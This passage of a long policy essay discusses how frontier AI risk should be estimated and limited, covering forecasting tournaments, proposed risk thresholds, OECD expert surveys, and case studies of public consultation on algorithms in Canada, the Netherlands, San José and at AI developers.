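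The two groups were furthest apart on AI. AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and superforecasters put it at about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. These forecasts predate ChatGPT, so they are poor evidence of what either group thinks now, but they show that careful people can still disagree widely after months of argument. The most and least worried forecasters gave similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators, so their disagreement was not mainly about the near future.

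The specialists were an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Around half of the specialists dropped out. The way the institute asked its questions may also have affected the forecasts. In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when answering in odds than in percentages. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, but the tournament had not tested this.

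When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and the typical member of either group did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

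This record doesn't settle whose estimates of catastrophic risk to believe. The institute found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The specialists' better record on AI progress might count slightly in favour of their higher estimates, but it rests on only four measures.

More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* notes that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so this meant five correct answers. In the spring of 2026, experts predicted that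 by the end of the year the best model would complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours at 80% reliability. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had finished.

Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was close on four of the five tests it discussed. On the fifth, a hacking test called Cybench, forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. Some had failed to extrapolate the existing trend, and many had thought that companies would be reluctant to report high scores. Hacking is also the first ability for which OpenAI had to use its highest rating.

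### When experts disagree

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a sample of educated members of the public scored far below the specialists and superforecasters, at about the third percentile. A government that wants to know whether a model will be able to attack a power grid next year should ask people who test models rather than hold a vote, which would add noise. It should preferably combine the testers' answers, since the median of the tournament's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

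Disagreement among experts weakens the claim that a decision simply follows from their findings. The wet-lab trial narrowed the range of views because it produced a result that everyone could see. No test can do the same for estimates of catastrophe by 2100 before a decision is due. A regulator faced with estimates of 12% and 2% would have to decide how cautious to be, and virologists and security engineers have no special training in that.

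The choice of experts also matters more when they disagree. Before anyone had tested a model, a panel of the tournament's AI specialists would have reported more than five times the risk that a panel of its superforecasters would have. Whoever appoints the panel can therefore influence its answer without interfering in its work. Affected communities may not be able to check a hacking test, but they can ask who picked the evaluators, what the evaluators believed beforehand and who pays them.

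## The case for experts estimating risk and the public setting its limits

The third view of frontier risk is that specialists should estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, and the public should decide how much of that risk to accept, either directly or through bodies that answer to it. On this view, a virologist is the right person to judge whether a model could help someone start an epidemic, but her opinion on whether faster drug research justifies a 1-in-1,000 chance of an epidemic counts no more than a bus driver's.

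In 1983 the US National Research Council advised federal agencies to clearly distinguish risk assessment, the scientific estimate of a danger, from risk management, the decision about what to do. By *Understanding Risk* (1996), the council thought a clean division was not enough. It wanted the people who bear a risk to help define the problem before the analysis starts, and analysis and public discussion to inform each other from then on.

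### Limits stated as probabilities

Other dangerous industries already have risk thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, safety engineers generally apply the ALARP principle, which requires an operator to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

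The effect of a risk limit depends on its unit as well as its number. If an airline fleet flies a million hours a year, the aviation limit allows one such failure every thousand years. At ten million hours a year, it allows one every hundred years, so the total risk can grow with traffic while every plane stays within the limit. Anyone setting a limit for AI would have to choose whether it applies to each model, each developer or all AI together.

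Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk, rather than setting risk thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a capability shows a harm is possible but not how likely it is, because likelihood also depends on things outside the model, such as who wants to carry out an attack. This makes it harder to work out how strong the safeguards need to be. With a risk threshold, a developer can calculate what safeguards are needed to stay within the limit.

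Ziosi and colleagues also note that the Federal Aviation Administration, not the aircraft makers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. This is a precedent for taking the decision away from the company that sells the product, but a weaker one for letting the public decide, because the regulator's staff are specialists too. The public's role is to elect the politicians who can change the regulator's instructions.

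Experts disagree about whether the comparison with aviation works. AISI and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, discussed it with nuclear, aviation and AI specialists at the AI Action Summit. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the session on the OECD's website, some participants objected that frontier AI keeps changing, has many uses and has little record of past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people started to discuss thresholds for it. That is a fair reply about the limit, which can be set without an accident record, but a weaker one about the estimate. Nuclear engineers can often estimate risk from the failure rates of a reactor's parts, whereas many frontier AI risks depend on what an attacker decides to do.

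### Who specialists think should set the limit

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the first survey about thresholds for advanced AI, which the OECD worked on with researchers from Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Of the 379 experts invited from the OECD's network and from AI research, 166 took part in September and October 2024. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are the average scores for who should set thresholds and who should contribute.

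| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |
| Academic and research institutions should give input | 1.43 |
| AI companies should give input | 1.12 |
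| The people most affected by the risks should give input | 1.04 |
| The public should give input | 0.66 |

The experts rejected the current arrangement, in which each company sets its own thresholds, more firmly than anything else in the survey. They wanted to hear from affected people almost as much as from companies. They were less keen on consulting the general public, and some commented that the public, including those most at risk, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much.

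That comment is a good reason to exclude lay people from measurement, but not from setting limits. The survey could not separate the two because its questions about who should set thresholds covered every type at once, including thresholds for the amount of computing used to train a model. It offered no statement for experts who wanted specialists to set capability thresholds and the public to set risk thresholds.

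The experts gave almost equal, lukewarm support to justifying a risk threshold by expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral (−0.02) about using the risks that people seem to accept in daily life, such as driving. No statement included the option of asking people directly.

The public consultation that ran alongside the survey, from 26 July to 1 October 2024, did not ask people how much risk is acceptable either. Anyone could answer its six open questions on the OECD's website, but these covered topics such as the usefulness of computing thresholds and the rules for systems that exceed a threshold. Only 45 people took part, at least three of whom had also filled in the expert survey, and they most often recommended technical papers on thresholds. The responses reflect the views of people who already follow AI policy more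 than those of the public.

One participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability" of harm. Many experts shared this worry, agreeing that the lack of reliable methods makes risk thresholds hard to use (1.23). They were exactly neutral on a strict rule against selling models that exceed the threshold, but they wanted risk thresholds to inform the decision (1.22).

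The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepts much of the case for public limits. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that the final decision on acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit needs "inclusive public discourse", along with input from diverse stakeholders and suitable governance structures. The report does not propose a structure, and ends by inviting researchers and organisations to comment by email. In the meantime, the Forum's members decide for themselves when their safeguards are good enough, as OpenAI did with Astra.

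### What risk people say they would accept

A later survey came closer to asking the public for a limit. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), University of Queensland psychologist Noetel describes his team's survey of 933 Australians. Ninety-four per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where he puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

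These answers do not give a single limit. A 1% chance of catastrophe is far higher than any risk an airline would be allowed to run, yet about half the sample did not rule it out when the reward was large enough. Even the 0.5% that most people would wait ten years for is far above the risk of flying. People may accept more risk when they get more in return, which is reasonable. But a regulator who took the 94% as the public's limit would write very different rules from one who took the answers about climate change.

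People also seem to care who benefits. Social Europe (2026) published a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries on how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers. Support for strict rules was highest when the job losses brought firms no extra profit, lower when profits rose, and lowest when new jobs appeared as well. The questions were about employment, not catastrophes, but the answers suggest that a probability alone leaves out something people care about.

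Most opinion polls are even less specific. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% of 1,277 US adults told Reuters/Ipsos in September 2026 that slowing AI development would be a good thing. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on a Politico poll in six countries, puts support for a pause to reduce risk between 45% and 51%. A government can learn from such polls that people want more caution, but not whether limiting the yearly risk to 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 would be cautious enough.

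Noetel's headline claim, that AI is 4,000 times riskier than people expect, combines a limit from the public with an estimate from forecasters. His range for the risk of catastrophe by 2100, 2% to 12%, matches the figures for superforecasters and AI specialists in the 2022 tournament. Better forecasts could make the gap between the estimate and the limit much larger or smaller, even if the public's limit stayed the same. Keeping the two separate lets officials update the estimate after every new test without reopening the argument about the limit.

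### An example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the public, through whatever body represents it, decides that a new model may raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills more than 1,000 people by at most 1 in 10,000. The UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people.

Experts then estimate the risk. They assume that criminals and hostile states make 20 serious attempts a year, and that each has a 0.10% chance of success without the model and 0.15% with it. The yearly risk that the model adds is roughly:

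attempts × increase in the chance of success × share of the increase that safeguards fail to stop

Without safeguards, the added risk is 20 × 0.05%, or 1 in 100, which is a hundred times the limit. The developer therefore needs safeguards that stop 99% of the increase, which would bring the added risk down to the limit of 1 in 10,000.

OpenAI published no required strength of this kind for Astra's safeguards. If Astra's refusals were the only protection, and their 91.5% rate meant that they stopped 91.5% of the added risk, the remaining added risk would be 8.5 in 10,000, more than eight times the limit. The refusal rate on test prompts doesn't measure how many real attacks would be stopped, but with a stated limit, outsiders would at least know what the developer has to prove.

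Researchers have started to build more detailed models of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues describe one method that breaks an attack into steps, estimates how often each step succeeds without AI, and uses test scores to estimate how much AI would help. Its developers have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Where there are few past cases, such models may have to rely on structured guesses from experts, and Ziosi and colleagues think the limitations of using such guesses for frontier AI remain underexplored.

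Suppose a second group of experts expects 200 attempts a year, perhaps because the model makes attacks so much easier that more people try. The same model with the same safeguards then adds a risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. To meet the limit, the developer would need safeguards that stop 99.9% of the increase.

### Value judgements inside the estimate

The main objection to dividing the work this way is that experts cannot estimate risk without making choices that the division leaves to the public. The participants at the AI Action Summit session acknowledged that thresholds are "laden with value judgements" and that putting a number on them can hide this. The same is true of estimates. The table shows how different choices change the estimate for the invented model with 99% safeguards.

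| Choice | Yearly risk that counts | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 attempts a year | 1 in 10,000 | Just meets it |
| 200 attempts a year | 10 in 10,000 | 10 times |
| The average of the two, 110 attempts | 5.5 in 10,000 | 5.5 times |
| 20 attempts, but ten companies release such a model | 10 in 10,000 | 10 times |
| 20 attempts, and the limit covers all such attacks, with or without the model | 201 in 10,000 | 201 times |

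The number of attempts is a matter of fact, but nobody will know it before the decision is due. Someone has to choose which guess to use, and the choice depends on whether blocking a safe model is worse than releasing a dangerous one. The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to add a safety margin for uncertainty. But developers define their own risk tiers under the Code, so they presumably also have a lot of influence over the size of the margin.

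The last two rows of the table also raise the question of whose risk the limit is supposed to control. Even without the model, 20 attempts a year with a 0.10% chance each give a 2% annual risk. Developers usually count only the risk their own model adds, and it would be odd to ban a model because of attacks it had nothing to do with. But a hospital patient is exposed to all of the risk, whoever adds it. If ten companies each add as much risk as the limit allows, together they add ten times the limit. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It also worries that a fixed standard could hold back careful developers if others use weaker safeguards. The public might well have views on how to weigh those two dangers.

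Experts also have to decide what to count. The example leaves out an attack that kills 900 people and one that closes hospitals for a month without an identifiable death. In a real study by the University of Queensland and MIT, described by UQ News (2026), 272 AI experts assessed 24 kinds of risk. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes extra precautions. But "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on a huge scale, such as the collapse of democratic norms. A narrower definition would probably have produced lower estimates.

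Such definitions can imply a price for a life. The MIT definition equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 a death. The UK's National Risk Register equates 1,000 deaths with tens of billions of pounds, or at least £10 million a death. Probably nobody intended either price, and the thresholds may only be rough markers, but anyone who uses the resulting estimates implicitly adopts the comparison.

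The objection leaves the testing to specialists, but it shows that the public has less control than it seems if it sets only the final number. A developer that dislikes the limit can meet it by assuming fewer attempts. Experts in the OECD survey agreed strongly (1.44) that companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold.

### Agreeing on the question first

Supporters of a division of labour can reply that the public should be involved earlier, as *Understanding Risk* recommended. Before anyone produces an estimate, the analysts and the people at risk would agree on which harms count, whether the limit covers added or total risk, and what to do when experts disagree. In the example, a group that included hospital staff might ask the analysts to count any attack that closes an emergency department for more than a week. It might also tell them to use the highest number of attempts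 that a credible expert defends. The analysts would then calculate the risk, and return to the group if they faced an important choice that nobody had foreseen.

Standards bodies already accept much of this in principle. Ziosi and colleagues list several standards under which organisations should identify affected people at the planning stage. One, using the example of self-driving cars, names pedestrians, taxi unions and disability advocates as well as passengers. Such a list is much harder to write for a frontier model, because it can be unclear what effects the model will have or who will bear them. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for involving affected people systematically are still limited or little used, although there is evidence that involving them leads to fairer definitions of the problem. They class this as a failure to apply agreed ideas rather than a disagreement among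 experts. They also name affected members of the public among those who should help tie risk limits to actual harms. But they left consultation itself out of their review to keep it manageable, so they offer little on how to do it.

Joint framing also has problems. People who have never seen a risk calculation may not realise that the number of attempts matters more than details such as the exact wording of the death toll. An invented example can help, since the group can change one figure at a time and see the effect. Real figures are more likely to bias the group's choice of limit. If the group already knows that a popular model would add a risk of 3 in 10,000, a limit of 3 in 10,000 may start to look sensible. It would be better to fix the limit and the method before the test results arrive, and to let the group revise them only for later models.

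The members will also disagree. A hospital that wants the model to find its security flaws may accept a higher limit than a town whose water supply depends on old computers. Framing the question together reveals that conflict earlier, but some authority still has to settle it. The experts in the OECD survey favoured separate risk thresholds for different kinds of harm (1.22), which would allow different limits for the town's water and the hospital's records. Separate thresholds would not determine how to treat a model that meets one limit and exceeds the other, which Ziosi and colleagues also list as an open problem.

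## Does consultation change decisions?

Proposals for involving the public, from a comment period to a public limit on risk, assume that the organisation in charge will act on what people tell it. Sceptics doubt this, arguing that an organisation that runs its own consultation chooses the questions, the participants and which answers to use, so it gains legitimacy without giving up any power.

### The charge of participation-washing

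Mona Sloane and colleagues warned against "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). The word suggests an organisation inviting outsiders in and then citing their presence as a sign that its product is fair. Sloane and colleagues also thought participation could exploit people, who may give their time and knowledge to a system that others own. Abeba Birhane and colleagues were more hopeful in *Power to the People?* (2022). They thought participation could give people more power over technology, but that organisations could also co-opt it, so it matters who benefits most.

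*The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, an article by researchers in The Conversation, calls the Canadian government's consultations on AI "largely theatrical" because AI adoption continued despite deep public concern, especially about facial recognition.

It is hard to prove whether consultation changes decisions. A government may listen carefully to opponents of facial recognition, disagree with them and go ahead. To show that a consultation was a formality, a critic needs to know what officials would have done without it, and officials rarely write that down. Defenders of consultation have the same problem, since an organisation that changes its plans afterwards may have been about to change them anyway.

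### Canada's assessments in practice

By August 2024, more than five years after the Directive took effect, Canadian departments had published 22 assessments, according to Kaye in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*. Nearly half covered systems used by Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC).

In IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to questions from Parliament, the department reported that it had not been found in breach of the Directive and had received a perfect score on the government's own compliance check. But the Directive does not require departments to consult their clients, so IRCC could get that score without consulting any visa applicants. IRCC also helped shape the assessment. The Conversation's *Canada should be transparent in how it uses AI to screen immigrants* explains that the department gave feedback to the officials developing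 it because its pilot for screening visa applications was one of the most concrete uses of AI in government at the time.

The quality of the forms varies, but Benoit Deshaies, who helps run the process at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, told Kaye that it has improved. IT departments often handled the early forms, and he suggested that technical staff without a background in law or human rights may not be equipped to do this. Departments do not have to work with his team.

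Many systems have no published assessment for outsiders to read. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a tracking project at Western University in Ontario that found published government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12. Some of the other tools probably fell outside the Directive, so the 4% is not a compliance rate.

The effect of consultation also depends on its timing. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat notes that a project's impact level can change only if the department completes a new assessment. If claimants reported a serious harm after publication, the department would not face stricter duties until it completed one.

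### What the register leaves out

Das and colleagues also coded all 409 entries in Canada's AI register using a framework that covers the algorithm, the bureaucratic process around it and the discretion of the staff who use it. About 86% of the systems are for government employees to use. About 24% of the entries do not specify what data the system uses. Few explain how departments train staff to interpret the results, and many do not mention that the results could be wrong.

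A tool for staff can still affect outsiders, so the 86% does not show that most of these systems hardly affect the public. The Canada Border Services Agency, for example, uses a name-matching tool to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers treat a flag. If officers pull a traveller aside, the traveller cannot find out from the register whether the officers had to do so or chose to.

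Das and colleagues also looked for Chinook, a much-criticised IRCC program that helps process applications for visas, study permits and work permits, but found no entry under that name in the register. The government may have left it out or listed it under another name, and an applicant who wants to object can't tell which. They conclude that such registers risk offering "visibility without contestability".

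The researchers studied only documents, so they could not see how officials actually use the systems or whom they talk to. One researcher did the first round of coding and the others refined it in discussion, without measuring how often they agreed. The government could reply that the register is unfinished. On its AI policy website, the OECD describes it as an early version with only basic features, which drew on existing records and is meant to gather feedback. A later version could record what outsiders asked for and what the department did about it, so that researchers could start to count the changes.

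### A lawyer who reads the forms

The published assessments have already helped some people who had no part in writing them. For a 2018 report on AI in Canada's immigration system, the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, sent the government 27 access-to-information requests. All 27 were still unanswered when it published the report, according to The Conversation.

Kaye reports that impact assessments from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) are the main public source on the automated systems that affect the clients of William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia. In March 2024, Tao noticed that IRCC had published a gender-based analysis alongside its assessment of a tool that sorts applications to Canada's international youth work programme. Such an analysis looks at how a system affects people of different sexes, ages and backgrounds. Tao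 and others had asked for these documents before, with little success. This one showed that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants.

A lawyer who knows that a client's file was placed in a category can ask whether the officer properly considered the file or relied on the category. Kaye does not report that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) changed the tool, and Tao remains critical of the assessment process. *Fair Process* (2025), Tao's master's thesis in law, uses immigration as a case study of automated decisions in Canadian administrative law.

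The lawyers benefited from publication, not from consultation. Publication gave them information they could use in disputes over individual cases without the department's goodwill. But only a lawyer could understand the document, and an applicant without one would probably never have found it.

### Fifteen Dutch algorithms

FRAIA, the Dutch rights assessment that officials complete through discussion, has had a more systematic trial. In 2023 the interior ministry commissioned Utrecht University and Rijks ICT Gilde, a government technology service, to guide public bodies through it. Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024) report on 15 of these pilots in *FRAIA in action*. The pilots covered algorithms used or planned by bodies including the tax authority, the military police, an education inspectorate and several municipalities. Each pilot usually took about five hours over two or three sessions,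 with three to twenty people in each session.

Hardly any of the attendees came from outside government and its suppliers. The attendance list has 51 distinct roles. Nearly all belong to officials or contractors, such as data engineers, privacy officers and legal advisers, and one is "Citizen". Some organisations asked what a citizens' panel would add. When an organisation could not decide whom to invite, the supervisors advised it to bring the employees who could answer the questions on the form.

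The employee who knows how an algorithm works is a sensible choice for filling in an assessment form, but may not be the best person to challenge the algorithm. Straatman and colleagues noticed that when organisations brought only essential staff, the group had limited discussion of some topics and could not ask critical questions about them. They also noticed that people who knew little about the case slowed the sessions down by arguing about the meaning of words, which frustrated the others. Organisers who invite affected people would need to brief them first.

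The assessments also came late. Almost all the organisations assessed an algorithm they had already developed or started using, so they were checking whether they had dealt with its risks. Some had not worked out beforehand who would receive the completed form or whether anyone would use it to make a decision.

Even so, the discussions had some effect. In some pilots, participants found ethical problems serious enough that the organisation had to review the case with the people responsible, even though the algorithm did not infringe a fundamental right. One participant reported that the process had revealed issues the organisation needed to act on, even outside the project. A session that included some of the people affected might find more than these five-hour discussions among colleagues did.

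Straatman and colleagues do not report how many algorithms changed. They collected feedback on the process, and Utrecht University did not normally see the completed forms. The organisations had volunteered, which may explain some of their enthusiasm and made them less likely to bring a very controversial algorithm. The ministry first invited only municipalities, but too few applied, and it struggled to fill the places even after it admitted other public bodies. Utrecht University had also developed FRAIA, so its staff were partly evaluating their own work.

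### San José's camera car

The best-documented case of a government changing its plans comes from San José, California. In July 2023 the city council told staff to find out whether software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on one of its vehicles and periodically drove it around one district. Companies used the images to train software to recognise potholes, blocked bike lanes and illegal dumping, as well as tents and vehicles that people were living in.

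The city's privacy office was already working on an impact assessment with AIMLab, a team at the research institute Data & Society. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) gives the team's account. Most of the residents who took part worked for immigrants' rights, and many feared that the city would use the software to penalise people living in vehicles instead of helping them to find housing. They asked what the technology was for and whether the city was doing enough about high rents, which push people into living in vehicles.

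While the assessment was under way, *The Guardian* ran a front-page story describing the pilot as the country's first automated surveillance of homelessness. After a fierce public reaction, the city dropped tents and lived-in vehicles from the software's targets and refocused the project on road safety.

Young and Kneese give the newspaper most of the credit. The article raised many of the same concerns as the residents had, but it got a faster response because it made them public. This judgement is fairly credible, because the team had a reason to credit its own assessment instead. But the city had always planned to consider the residents' views before it used the technology more widely, so it might have made the same change a few months later without the article.

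The assessment may have had more influence over what the city did instead. Residents had named road safety as a priority, so when the original plan became embarrassing, the city could use the cameras for that. Without the assessment, the article might have led the city to cancel the project or wait for the criticism to die down.

City staff told the team that holding the assessment in public, or publishing it earlier, could have answered some of the concerns in the article. Young and Kneese recommend public sessions, with separate ones for the people most at risk, and direct reports to senior decision-makers. They also suggest that assessors work with journalists, but acknowledge that assessors usually need an organisation's cooperation to examine a system before launch, and that an organisation expecting a front-page story may refuse.

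### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked the public

AI developers have run consultations too. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, asked Americans which risks of language models OpenAI should treat as most important. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the exercise, which ran on the foundation's voting platform. Over two weeks, 1,000 people chosen to match the country's demographics compared pairs of statements about what would make AI safe for the public, and could add their own.

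The final pool had 136 statements, 44 of them from participants, and the five that ranked highest all came from participants. If authorship made no difference, this would happen only about 3 times in 1,000. The organisers' list therefore seems to have missed things that people cared about. Low vote counts may instead explain the result, because statements that participants added late would have had fewer votes, and scores based on few votes are more likely to end up at the very top or bottom of a ranking.

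Participants wanted regulation instead of a "Wild West" and cared more about good governance than about any one technical risk. They worried about people relying too much on systems they don't fully understand, and about misuse for misinformation, hate speech and violence. The organisers recommended, among other things, that OpenAI monitor the effects of its models after release, test for overreliance, and share data on how people use them. Six participants discussed the results with OpenAI.

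OpenAI responded that it had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, attended the discussion and considered the findings in its wider work on public input. Citizens Foundation names no model or policy that OpenAI changed, though it was presenting the exercise as a success and had no obvious reason to leave one out. OpenAI had not tied the exercise to any particular decision, so participants could not check later whether it had listened.

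In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic turned the most widely supported proposals into a constitution, trained a model on it, and compared that model with one trained on a constitution written by its own staff. The two constitutions overlapped by about half, with the public's version putting more emphasis on impartiality and on making the chatbot accessible. The two models did about equally well on language and math tests, but the one trained on the public's version showed less social bias.

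Both models were for research, and Anthropic did not release them. But in 2024 it took one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, and added it to the constitution for its commercial Claude 3 models. The change was small, but people outside the company suggested it and it reached a public product. It was also easy to accept, because it fitted the company's existing aims and did not delay a release.

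These exercises have ended, but in August 2025 OpenAI reported on a successor, a survey of more than 1,000 people in different countries about how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants, and changed the document in some places where the two differed. The survey had more influence than the 2023 exercise, probably because OpenAI had a specific text to revise. The company still chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on.

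Frazier's proposed council would take the choice between constitutions away from developers, but nobody has set it up. These consultations were mostly about how a model should behave once people are using it. They did not cover the most dangerous decisions, such as how much hacking ability is too much or whether a particular model should go on sale.

### Hearings on data centres

Residents have a stronger position on the data centres that developers of frontier models need. In much of the United States, a company needs local permission, such as a zoning change, to build one. Officials usually have to announce a public hearing before they vote, and residents can sue if officials break the rules.

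In December 2023, Prince William County in Virginia held a hearing on a plan for a large complex of data centres next to a Civil War battlefield. The hearing lasted more than 24 hours and many residents spoke against the plan, but the county board approved it. Some residents sued, and in August 2025 a judge voided the approval because the county had not properly advertised the hearing. The developers appealed.

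The judge ruled for the residents on a point of procedure, the advertising of a hearing, without deciding whether the data centres were a good idea. That was enough to hold up an enormous project. OpenAI's critics could not do the same with Astra, because no law required a hearing.

Figures on stalled data centres may overstate the effect of opposition. Data Center Watch, a project run by an AI security firm, counted $64 billion of American projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. Only $18 billion of that was blocked. Projects also stall for lack of electricity or money, so some might have been late anyway. A company whose application fails can apply in another county.

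Residents at these hearings mostly object to noise, water use and electricity bills, and rarely to the models the computers will train. A refusal protects the neighbourhood but does little about the risks of the model, which the developer can train elsewhere. The hearings are a useful comparison because, by law, the company must get permission, the hearing comes before the vote, and residents can ask a court to enforce the procedure.

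### When input made a difference

In these cases, organisations changed their plans when changing them was easy or refusing had serious consequences. San José could keep its cameras and drop the part that had caused a scandal. Anthropic could add a sentence about disability rights without delaying a product. In Prince William County, a court imposed consequences that the hearing had not. In the Dutch pilots, most organisations had already paid for their algorithms, and hardly anyone present had a personal reason to insist on changes.

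Developers have been readier to take the public's advice on how a chatbot behaves than on when to release a model, perhaps because a delay may lose a company customers, while the people at risk usually cannot penalize it for refusing. This is another reason to consult on thresholds early, since a definition is easier to change before a model exceeds it. Where a company loses little by refusing and much by changing course, affected communities probably need a stronger power than the right to be heard, such as the power to delay.

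But this pattern comes from a handful of cases that are not a random sample. Organisers tend to describe consultations that worked, and journalists tend to describe scandals. A cautious official who drops a feature after one phone call from a tenants' association may leave no record at all. The sceptics could be missing quiet changes like this one, but they could also be right about hundreds of consultations that nobody wrote up.

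### An experiment

An experiment could settle much of this question. Researchers would recruit public bodies that are planning algorithms and ask each one to write down its intended design and decision before talking to anyone outside. They would then randomly assign the bodies to three groups. The first would complete its usual assessment, the second would also consult the people the system will affect, and the third would do both and have to publish a reply to those people's main objections. Reviewers who did not know the assignments would compare each body's original plan with its final one.

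The reviewers would need to agree in advance on what counts as a change. Cancelling a system, removing a target group or adding a way to appeal would count, but rewording a leaflet would not. Researchers should also check on each system a year later, because a consultation that changes a plan does not necessarily improve it. A survey could test the sceptics' other claim, that consultation makes the public more willing to accept a decision even when it has not changed the decision.

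Such a study would have to be fairly large. If 10% of plans change substantially without consultation and 30% change with it, researchers would need about 60 systems in each of three groups, or 180 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Canada published 22 assessments in the first five years of its scheme, so the study would need several countries. The European Union's new duties, which start in December 2027, could provide enough cases. Researchers could offer money and help with consultation to a random selection of public bodies, so nobody would have to withhold a legal right.

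There are too few frontier developers for an experiment like this. But a developer could give a regulator a sealed copy of its draft thresholds before consulting anyone, and the regulator could later publish the draft next to the final version. If the two were repeatedly identical, and developers gave vague replies to serious objections, it would be hard to argue that the consultations were more than a formality.

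## Can members of the public judge harms that have not happened?

Even a developer that intended to act on public advice would need to know whether the advice was good. Sceptics doubt that the public can give good advice about harms that have never happened, because nobody has experienced them.

Institutions in the United States and Britain have faced this question several times since the 1970s, in cases involving engineered microbes, a particle collider, asteroids and a plan to cool the climate. Courts heard some of these cases, and panels of residents considered others.

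### The worst-case rule

Agencies that write impact statements under the US National Environmental Policy Act often don't know what the effects of a project will be. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that advises on the Act, issued a rule for such cases. An agency had to obtain any missing information that was essential to its choice, unless the cost was exorbitant. If it didn't obtain the information, it had to weigh the need for the action against the possible harm. If it then went ahead, it had to publish a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was.

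Many agencies and private parties asked the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) to change its rule requiring a worst-case analysis. In 1983 the CEQ suggested limiting the analysis to harms above some minimum probability, but withdrew the suggestion after critics said it would weaken the study of unlikely disasters. Its next proposal, in 1985, drew 184 comments, including 81 from business and 39 from private citizens. The final version, published in the Federal Register (1986), dropped the worst-case analysis, which the CEQ thought could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation".

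Under the 1986 rule, an agency that could not get important information still had to consider catastrophic effects, even very unlikely ones, as long as the analysis rested on credible evidence and not on "pure conjecture". The agency had to say that the information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, evaluate the possible effects by methods that scientists generally accept, and report responsible opposing views. It no longer had to state how probable the harm was, although the CEQ encouraged agencies to do so when they had reliable figures.

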